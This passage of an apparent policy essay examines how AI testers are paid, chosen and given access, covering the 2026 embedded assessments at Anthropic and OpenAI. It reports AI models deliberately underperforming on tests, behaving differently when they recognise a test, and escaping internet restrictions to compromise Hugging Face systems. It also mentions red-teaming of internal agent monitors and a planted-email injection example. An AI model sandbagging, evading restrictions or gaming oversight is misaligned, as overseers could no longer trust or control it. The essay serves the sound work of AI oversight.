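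Disclosing the conflict may not help either. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in an earlier article that investors cannot accurately adjust for a disclosed conflict and that disclosure could even make auditors more biased, according to a summary on Management And Accounting Web.

### Sponsorship of drug trials

Medicine has a large body of research on what happens when companies pay for tests of their own products. A 2012 review by Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, found that across 48 studies, industry-funded research was 1.32 times as likely as other research to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a review of surgical research. Cochrane's 2017 update drew on 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials, and *Epistemic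 Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes its results as the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews.

The comparison does not prove that money caused the difference, because companies may mostly pay to test drugs that already look promising. To address this, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared psychiatric trials that tested the same pairs of drugs under different sponsors. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. HT World's *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials* quotes Oostrom's estimate that removing this effect would roughly halve the gap between sponsored drugs and their rivals.

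The sponsored trials did not appear to be badly run. The 2012 review found no difference between the groups in the usual risk-of-bias ratings, but it found conclusions that the data did not justify. Oostrom found that selective publication was an important part of the explanation, and that registering trials in advance may reduce the problem.

A developer can select reports in the same way even if every tester is honest. Suppose the retailer hires three firms, each with a 30% chance of missing the flaw in the refund agent. The chance that at least one of them produces a clean report is about 66% (1 minus 0.7 cubed). If the retailer is allowed to show the bank only that report, the bank learns very little from it. Paying the firms from a central fund would not solve this unless the fund also kept a record of every test and controlled which results were released.

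Sponsors can influence the results of red teaming even more than those of drug trials, because red teaming has no standard equivalent of a disease to treat or a dose to give. Feffer and colleagues' experiment with rewritten instructions showed that the wording of a task strongly affects the number of successful attacks. Whoever pays for a test should therefore have to commit to its scope in advance.

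### When the client wants to find flaws

Unlike a polluting plant, which gains nothing from a high reading, a developer may gain a great deal from learning about a flaw before release. The retailer, for example, loses money whenever its agent pays a false claim. A security chief whose red team reports no serious findings may be disappointed and look for a better firm next year. If the renewal odds in the earlier example were reversed, to 80% after a harsh report and 50% after a mild one, the tester would gain $300,000 by being candid.

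The best objection to the claim that payment by the client biases the result is that clients want to know about their flaws. This is often right for private testing, but the objection is much weaker when the report has other readers. For example, a retailer's engineers want to know about every flaw, but its sales staff want a document that reassures its bank. The retailer can also encourage the testers to find everything and then negotiate over what the bank may see. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) reports that disputes over publication already threaten the independence of evaluations at leading AI companies.

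Bug bounties explicitly reward discovery, because a company pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report. In the earlier example, a $300,000 bounty for a serious flaw would cancel out what the tester loses by being candid. The company also has less need to trust bounty hunters, since it can usually check a reported flaw by repeating the attack.

The company still has a good deal of control over a bounty programme. It normally decides which parts of the product are in scope, whether a report is valid, how severe the flaw is and what it will pay. If the retailer made payments out of scope, hunters would have no financial reason to test them. Hunters also have an incentive to exaggerate severity. They earn nothing for a careful search that finds no flaws, so a month with few or no reports could mean that the agent is safe or that the hunters went elsewhere.

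Kalkar and colleagues propose paying evaluators at agreed stages, such as when they deliver a package of evidence that others can inspect. Evaluators would not earn more for finding more failures, and their payment would not depend on a favourable result. This arrangement suits a test meant to tell outsiders whether a system meets set criteria. In an open-ended search for unknown flaws, a bounty can usefully supplement it.

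### What separation costs in knowledge

A tester whom the developer did not choose may be more candid but know less about the system. The flaws that such a tester misses can cancel out the gain in candour, especially if the product is complicated and the tester is poorly suited to it.

In Gujarat this drawback was small. The auditors followed standard procedures, and each plant visit took about a day. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the scheme cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's affairs.

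AI testing probably belongs in that category. If a team needs four weeks to learn a developer's systems and works ten weeks a year, it spends 40% of a one-year assignment learning. Over a three-year assignment, that falls to about 13%, if the systems do not change too much. Testers on the longer assignment have more time to become friendly with the developer, but the developer still has no say in whether they stay.

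Random assignment also works best when there are many interchangeable testers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of the most capable AI models. Each organisation tends to specialise, for example in deception or biological risks, so a lottery could pick one without the relevant expertise. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a committee match testers to tasks instead. Qualified organisations would submit test plans, and the committee would compare prices only among technically adequate plans. The developer could object to a tester that had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but it could not pick a replacement.

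Matching preserves more knowledge than a lottery, but it gives the committee discretion, and developers and testers will both try to influence its choices. The lottery seems better for routine checks that many firms can do, but a committee with published rules is probably worth the risk for specialised work.

### Ways to pay for testing

The main payment models differ in who picks the tester as well as in who supplies the money.

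| Model | Who picks the tester | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | The developer | The developer | Testers compete to please the client |
| Pooled fund | The fund's administrator | Developers jointly | Voluntary contributors can withdraw |
| Levy for an overseer | The audited company | The company pays both its auditor and the levy | The auditor still depends on the client |
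| Review ordered by a regulator | The regulator or the company | The company | Someone must first decide that a review is necessary |
| Public testing body | The government | Usually taxpayers | Budgets and priorities depend on politics |

AI developers commonly pay their evaluators directly. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluation organisations generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. Philanthropic funding does not make an evaluator fully independent, because the evaluator may still need the developer's goodwill to test the next model. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to provide evaluations inside the company. Kalkar and colleagues cite it as an example of evaluation that a developer commissions and pays for.

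Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show how an assessment can fail when the party being assessed pays for it. Banks paid rating agencies to assess the securities they wanted to sell. Kalkar and colleagues write that a bank denied the top rating by one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, and securities backed by risky mortgages kept top ratings until the housing market collapsed.

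Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Ratings were unreliable even in a highly concentrated market, although defenders of direct payment point out that a large agency has a valuable reputation to protect. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which agencies would collect payment upfront. That makes it harder for a company to withhold a fee over an unwelcome rating, but the agency still has a reason to please the company to win its next contract.

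Pooled funds can keep a company from choosing and directly paying its own tester. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which it estimates at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund and select and pay the assessors. The plan relies on companies being willing to join, and a company that disliked the results could presumably leave.

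Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about online content, illustrates that weakness. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust and cannot take it back, and the trust rather than Meta holds the board members' contracts. But the board depends on Meta for further contributions. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that a fund for AI testing should be compulsory. Under their proposal, one body would decide which organisations may do the testing, and a separately governed administrator would collect the money and assign the work. The administrator could pay the testers without seeing their findings.

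Their plan also sets aside money for repeating tests, responding to incidents and retesting after repairs. Neither the companies nor the original testers could veto that spending. This would help because a developer that has just paid for a test and a repair may be reluctant to pay again to learn whether the repair worked. Nobody has yet tried the plan at the proposed scale, and some of the researchers behind it work for AI evaluation organisations, which could benefit from such a fund.

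**Levies** show that a compulsory fund is legally and practically possible. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the auditors of listed companies. Companies and securities dealers must pay fees to support it. Kalkar and colleagues model their fund on the PCAOB, but it only oversees the auditors, whom companies still hire and pay. Drug regulation is a closer precedent. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid fees that help finance the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their trial results, and they cannot choose another reviewer. But they still run the trials themselves, so this is also only a partial model for independent testing.

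**A regulator can also order a review.** The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can require a bank or other regulated firm to be reviewed by an independent "skilled person". Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. A reviewer appointed by the firm may still have some incentive to please it, but must also satisfy the regulator to get more such work. For AI, this arrangement would cost little when nothing seemed wrong, but it would miss problems that gave nobody a reason to order a review.

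**Public testing bodies** do not need fees from developers. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while its US counterpart has far less. A public body can still favour a domestic company that its government wants to succeed. It may also struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and a change of government can alter its priorities or budget.

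Insurers could also pay for tests, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues think this deserves particular attention. Koivula and Tlaie point out that insurance is easier to arrange for cars than for AI, where a single failure could affect many customers around the world at once.

### Limits on a tester's other income

Where clients still pay testers directly, rules can at least reduce a firm's dependence on one client. Brundage and colleagues found limits of 10% or 15% of annual fees in other fields. Under such a limit, the expected loss from candour in the earlier example would still be $300,000, but it would be a smaller share of the firm's income. The loss is 30% of yearly income if the retailer is the firm's only client, and 4.5% if the retailer supplies 15% of that income.

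A limit of this kind works less well if every client prefers mild reports. Each Gujarat auditor could serve many plants, so losing one would have mattered little, but a reputation for strictness might have driven away the others too. Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors after a set period. Rotation caps what a tester can earn from one client, though Gujarat's three-year rotation limit evidently did not prevent false reports.

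Income from other services can be a larger problem than the testing fee. Before Enron collapsed, Arthur Andersen earned millions from consulting for the energy company while also auditing it. Suppose the security firm also hopes for $2 million of other work from the retailer, with the same odds of getting it. A harsh report then puts $3 million at risk instead of $1 million, and the expected cost of candour is $900,000.

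The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that created the PCAOB, bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule to stop AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. An evaluator that hopes to sell a repair has a reason to exaggerate the flaw, and once it has made the repair, it has a reason to pass its own work in the retest.

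Barring testers from repairing the flaws they find has a drawback, because the people who found a flaw often understand it best. The retailer's testers could reasonably explain in their report why the attack worked and what a sound repair would have to achieve. The retailer's engineers, or another firm, would then design and build the repair, and the original testers could attack it without judging their own work.

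The retailer could adopt several of these safeguards without a law or a fund. The board's audit committee could choose the testing firm, agree on a fixed fee for three years, forbid the firm to sell repairs, and pay a second firm to repeat a random fifth of the tests. For the first two years, the firm's next contract would not depend on its latest report. The retailer would still be the client, though, and a bank with enough bargaining power might prefer to choose the firm itself and send the retailer the bill.

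## Access for outside testers and the risk of closeness

A testing firm that the bank chose and paid would have no obligation to the retailer, but it might still test the refund agent badly. If its staff can only email the agent and see how it responds, they learn roughly what a dishonest customer could learn in the same time. They can't inspect the payment controls or the records of earlier failures, or ask the engineers which parts of the system they rushed. The retailer could give the testers this access, but it would then also decide who comes in, what they see and how much they may publish. After a few months in the building, the testers would know the engineers by name and hope to be invited back.

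AI developers and their evaluators faced this trade-off in 2026. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested AI models remotely, before release. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue for embedded assessments, in which evaluators have employee-like access and usually work in the developer's offices. Several such visits took place that year, on quite different terms.

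### What access consists of

Access can include models, infrastructure, people, documents and the time to use them. A developer can give some of these freely and restrict others.

What outside testers can learn about a model depends heavily on which version they receive. A developer can offer the product that customers will use, a version without some of its safeguards, or a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved partway through its development. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside testers received early checkpoints of GPT-5. Those who worked on cybersecurity and biology tried the model with and without its safety measures. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer, which helped them spot cases in which the model deliberately performed below its ability.

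Infrastructure includes the systems that train a model, run it and monitor its behaviour. Access to people can include formal interviews, meetings and message channels. The most important documents are often internal ones, such as incident reports and logs.

In the retailer's case, a tester with access to the agent alone might see an improper payment go through. With access to the infrastructure, the tester would also see that no other program checks payments before the money leaves. The tester might learn from an old incident report that a clerk had noticed the same problem in the spring, and from an engineer why nobody fixed it. These last three facts are much more useful for judging whether the problem will recur, but they aren't available from outside.

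Evaluators can get some of this without being embedded in the company. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risks of its models. METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For a 2026 review, it received answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report. But this method requires evaluators to know what to ask for. An embedded evaluator can follow up on a surprising log entry the same afternoon, and Charnock and colleagues count this flexibility among the main benefits of embedding.

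They recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who assess similar risks, or as senior researchers who work on making models behave as intended. The developer should grant further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the evaluators that reason.

### What tests of the finished model miss

A test shortly before release can show what customers will be able to do with a model, but it comes too late for some other risks. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, sets out three limitations of such tests in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

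Outside testing can come too late, because developers use new models internally, often long before release, and a model can do damage during that time. In 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo points out that this problem arose much earlier in development than the stage outsiders usually test, so even a perfect test of the final version could not have prevented it.

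Many risks depend on the company as much as on the model. A model that sometimes misbehaves is less dangerous if the developer's monitoring covers every place where it runs and someone responds to the alarms. An outside tester with access only to the model can't check the monitoring or the response.

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Testers who can read records from training and everyday internal use can compare them with the test results.

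For these reasons, Apollo Research proposes *training-run assessments*, in which outsiders examine how a model developed during the later stages of its training. They would review intermediate checkpoints, samples of the model's behaviour during training, the reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. Engineers similarly hold that a weld should be inspected before it is painted. Apollo plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it would gain if developers adopted the idea, but the Hugging Face incident supports its point about timing.

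Outside testers can sometimes contribute more by reviewing a developer's experiments than by getting more access to run their own. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make them through further training. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat these experiments, so OpenAI asked them to review its methods and results instead. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. This approach suits cases where the developer has already run the right experiment, but it works less well when the developer has not thought of the right question.

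### Minimum conditions for an outside evaluation

AEF-1 is a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, under the headings of independence, access and transparency. The independence conditions should let readers tell what ties the evaluator has to the developer, and the access conditions should let them tell whether the evaluator could see enough to support its conclusions. Transparency covers what the evaluator may publish, including the conditions it worked under.

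Such a standard matters because developers used to treat those conditions as secret. OpenAI's 2025 announcement includes sample extracts from its contracts with testers that list the terms of the agreement as confidential. A tester bound by that clause could not freely tell readers that the company had refused access to an important system. The contracts also required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, which OpenAI described as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy.

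In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit research lab Transluce says it will use the AEF-1 standard to document the conditions of its work in its final report. It has already disclosed that neither it nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. It will also report what access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

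Disclosure makes refusing access worse for the developer, though it doesn't give testers any more access. Suppose the retailer withholds the payment logs from the bank's testers. Under a secret contract, the bank would read a report without serious findings and might conclude that payments were safe. If the report had to mention the refusal, the bank would know that nobody had checked the payments.

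### The first visits to Anthropic and OpenAI

The first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming a subset of the systems that monitor and secure the AI agents Anthropic uses internally, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic received a 26-page report, while some METR staff saw only a redacted copy. By the time METR published an account of the exercise that month, Anthropic had patched some of the vulnerabilities, one of them within 24 hours.

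That repair is encouraging, and closeness makes such speed possible because a tester in the building can take a fault straight to the person who can fix it. But a patch within a day is more likely to be a correction than corrective action, and one fast repair is little evidence of how harder faults will be handled. The restrictions on the full report were also a drawback, because when only a few of a tester's colleagues can read the findings, fewer people can notice a mistake or an overly generous severity rating.

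METR's next embedded assessment followed the Hugging Face incident. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's agents had behaved. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access relevant data about the infrastructure. OpenAI thus kept them from some of the most direct evidence. There was also so much material that they had to delegate a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

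In October, METR reported on a longer exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks stress-testing the company's internal system for detecting misbehaviour by its models. They too found several new vulnerabilities. Both AI companies had their own staff working on these defences, yet small teams of outsiders found new faults at each within three weeks. This is perhaps the best evidence that embedded testing adds something, though the same people might also have found the faults with good remote access.

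### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic had also just signed a White House accord on outside evaluation. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators would see that information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

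Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic had no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

Anthropic had no veto, but it could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report, published on November 5, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details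 from helping rival developers move faster.

METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even this was difficult, because describing some redactions clearly would have revealed their contents.

The work had begun in August, two months before the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment, reports that it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews. That is about 28 weeks of one person's work, roughly nine times as much as the March pilot. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

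METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

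The redactions matter a good deal because the range is so wide. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. Readers who could see the evidence might favour 1.3 or 3, but without it they have to rely on METR's judgement. The more a developer redacts, the more a report's credibility depends on the independence and skill of the people who wrote it.

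Anthropic's reason for the redactions may well be sound. Publishing details of how a company speeds up its research would help rivals and could increase the risk METR was studying. But outsiders can't check whether each redaction served that purpose. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrowly defined right to redact, with editorial control left to the evaluator and a note on whether the gaps affect the conclusions. Of these, METR had the note, but Anthropic's right to redact "any non-public information" was broader than recommended, since almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public.

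### OpenAI's November agreements

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed Anthropic in promising independent evaluators employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a first round, each with its own subject and terms.

Apollo Research has the largest team whose size is public. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely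 because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge, and it calls this right essential to the pilot.

A separate rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish information from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule keeps office rumours out of a public report. But whenever Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns what someone has told the evaluators, which could make a cautious employee say less.

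METR's first assessment under the agreement covers misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI defined the assessment around that run, but METR sets its own priorities within it, subject to the agreed access and resources. METR looks for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. The two organisations have a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, which would cover the monitors.

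Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour over six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member involved and decides whether to grant more access. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though dangers inside the company were a large part of the reason for embedding evaluators. It will give the complete report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside management will read the unpublished findings.

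Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. This work may be very useful for safety, but in the terms of the first section, it is closer to second-party testing, or even engineering support, than to an outside check.

The assessments with a known length differ widely in size, and in what the testers could see or publish.

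| Assessment | Staff and time | One important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Covered only some of the monitoring systems |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Six days on site | Investigators could not query the model involved |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, reported in October | Two people, three weeks | Covered only the internal monitoring system |
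| METR at Anthropic, August to October | About 2.5 full-time staff, eleven weeks | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six people, four months | Employees' statements need confirmation or other proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six weeks | No published results on internal-only models |

The agreements cover reporting in more detail than repairs. Transluce's summary of its terms, for example, includes no deadline for OpenAI to fix what Transluce finds. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI had published for its assessors in September included giving the company time to fix findings before publication. This is reasonable when publishing a fault would help an attacker. But a developer with unlimited time could delay a report by not finishing the repair.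 A fixed period would avoid this, since the report would be published whether or not the fix was ready.

### Whether the access goes far enough

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators and its decision to let them in voluntarily. But he argues that the programme falls well short of what Altman promised in September, and that OpenAI appears to be retreating from that promise. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which suggests it wants to stay separate, but it is unusual for an auditor's client to be a potential buyer.

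Transluce agrees with the central complaint. It says its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like", and describes the pilot as a first step towards a fuller assessment in early 2027.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all. Apollo can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

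Suppose that three of a company's 100 engineers know about a serious problem, and outside evaluators interview fifteen engineers picked at random. The evaluators have about a 39% chance of meeting at least one of the three. If the company picks the fifteen, the chance could be higher, because the company may know who is best informed, or it could be zero, if the company leaves out all three. If any engineer can approach the evaluators in confidence, they can learn about the problem regardless of who is picked, provided that one of the three is willing to talk.

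OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and they can ask the company to confirm what they have learned informally. The limits on conversation can still be serious, because access to a model helps evaluators answer the questions they brought, while conversations with staff are more likely to reveal questions they missed.

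Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Readers can accept a short opinion from a financial auditor because they broadly know what the auditor checked and how. There is much less agreement on how to assess AI risk, so Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public.

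Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) partly answers this by proposing to build assessments around specific safety claims by the developer, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. The four questions in Apollo's OpenAI pilot follow this plan. A precise claim makes a report easier to interpret even after redactions, but it also narrows attention to what the developer is willing to claim. The approach therefore works best alongside a more open search. Cotra's objection applies most strongly to assessments like METR's November report, where the evidence was ambiguous and the public could see only part of it.

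Other doubts are about how close testers are to the companies they test. SE Gyges asked in the title of a September 2026 essay whether METR is a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR needs Anthropic's consent to see unreleased models and internal records, which no other organisation can supply. An evaluator that values such access has the same kind of reason to write a mild report as a firm that wants its contract renewed. Money is probably not the main problem, since METR took no payment for its November assessment and had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August.

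METR has nonetheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026, it concluded that a section of the company's risk report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other faults, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had given METR far more access between the two reviews, so the criticism in May evidently did not end the relationship.

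This is better evidence than a promise of independence, but it comes from one company in a year when AI developers were under unusual public pressure to give evaluators access. It would be more convincing if the company kept granting access after a harsh report, at a time when few people were watching. Readers also can't see which criticisms an evaluator softened.

### Keeping secrets safe

Developers have good reason to worry that evaluators with close access may leak what they learn. An embedded evaluator is likely to come across sensitive information unrelated to the assessment, such as plans for the next product. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers vet evaluators, keep them physically away from unrelated work, supervise them and limit what they can take out of the building.

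Embedding can also be the safer option. Remote evaluators often have to keep confidential material on their own computers, and small non-profits are attractive targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole an access key for publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers systematically probed its public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes no sensitive information got out, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. Evaluators who work on the developer's own machines, as at Anthropic and OpenAI, don't need to take the most sensitive data away.

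If the retailer supplies the tester's laptop, it may also be able to see which records the tester opens, and a manager could use this to work out where the investigation is heading. Security staff may overlook this risk. The retailer could reduce it by letting only its security team read the activity logs, and only to investigate a suspected leak.

### Resident inspectors, rotation and cooling-off periods

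Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have kept inspectors on site for decades. Charnock and colleagues cite the US laws behind both practices, which entitle inspectors to much of what AI evaluators have to negotiate. Under section 50.70 of the federal nuclear regulations, a power plant's operator must provide office space for inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and give them immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees. Plant staff may not tell others that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. In banking, section 481 of Title 12 of the US Code lets federal examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

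Plant inspectors don't need an invitation from the manager, so a manager who dislikes a report can't keep them out. This removes the dependence on goodwill that troubles METR's critics, but it doesn't stop inspectors and managers from becoming friends.

The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports, while bank examiners' reports are generally confidential. A bank supervisor can still order a bank to change its behaviour without telling the public. Evaluators such as Apollo or Transluce have no such power, and their influence comes mainly from what they publish, so a broad right of redaction weakens them far more than it would weaken a bank examiner.

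Regulators rotate their staff to limit familiarity. The NRC has normally limited an inspector's stay at one plant to seven years. Rotation loses knowledge, but an organisation can reduce the loss by replacing people one at a time instead of all at once. If an evaluator keeps six people at a developer and replaces one every three months, each person stays for eighteen months, and five of the six always have at least three months' experience of the company.

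Rotation may not achieve much by itself. In the last of the experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, people favoured the side they worked for whether or not they had got to know their clients, and a three-year limit did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. Rotation protects against friendship, but the developer can still refuse the evaluator's next request for access, and a new team from the same organisation depends on the developer as much as the old one did.

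A cooling-off period deals with a different temptation, the hope of a job. US law bars senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave the supervisor, from taking paid work at a bank they recently examined. Without such a rule, an examiner could use the final months of an inspection to try to win a job at the bank.

AI companies also use cooling-off periods, partly to protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues list them among such protections, since they can stop an evaluator from taking one developer's plans to a rival. A clause written for that purpose might still let the evaluator join the company being assessed, the move that matters most for candour. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research, an evaluator, bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it, and a firm job offer there could reasonably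 count as such an interest.

Long waiting periods are harder to impose in a field this small, where AI developers are among the most obvious employers for people leaving an evaluation organisation. A one-year ban on joining any developer they have ever assessed might leave experienced evaluators with almost nowhere to work, and might deter good candidates from the job. A narrower rule could cover only the developers a person had assessed in the past year, and the evaluation organisation could pay part of their salary during the ban.

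## The authority of in-house red teams

A company's own red team often lacks authority, even though it doesn't have to negotiate for access or wait to be invited back. The retailer's testers may know the refund agent better than any outside tester could, and they may prove that a planted email triggers payments. But if the product manager alone decides when to launch, the company can still release the agent on schedule.

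US bank supervisors faced a similar problem when they asked what makes one employee's criticism of another's work effective. Their 2011 answer is still one of the clearest, although they have since replaced it with a weaker one.

### Effective challenge in banking

Banks use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan, to price investments and to estimate how much capital they need. A bad model can be very expensive, so banks employ validators to check models that other people built. In the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, supervisors set out what they expected of this work. (The OCC is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.)

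Their guiding principle was *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get appropriate changes made. It depends on incentives, competence and influence.

Challengers have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and when their pay and the bank's culture reward criticism. The supervisors treated independence as a way to improve those incentives. They accepted that separate reporting lines could support independence, but held that it should be judged by actions and outcomes. Competent challengers understand the business that uses the model as well as the mathematics. Their influence comes from explicit authority, stature within the organisation and support from senior management. Validators were supposed to have the authority to challenge developers and take their findings higher, and their own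 boss needed enough stature to get problems fixed in good time.

The supervisors also suggested judging influence by the record of cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or the way it used one. The retailer could similarly list its red team's last ten serious findings and count how many changed a product before launch. If none did, the team has little influence, regardless of its position on the organisation chart.

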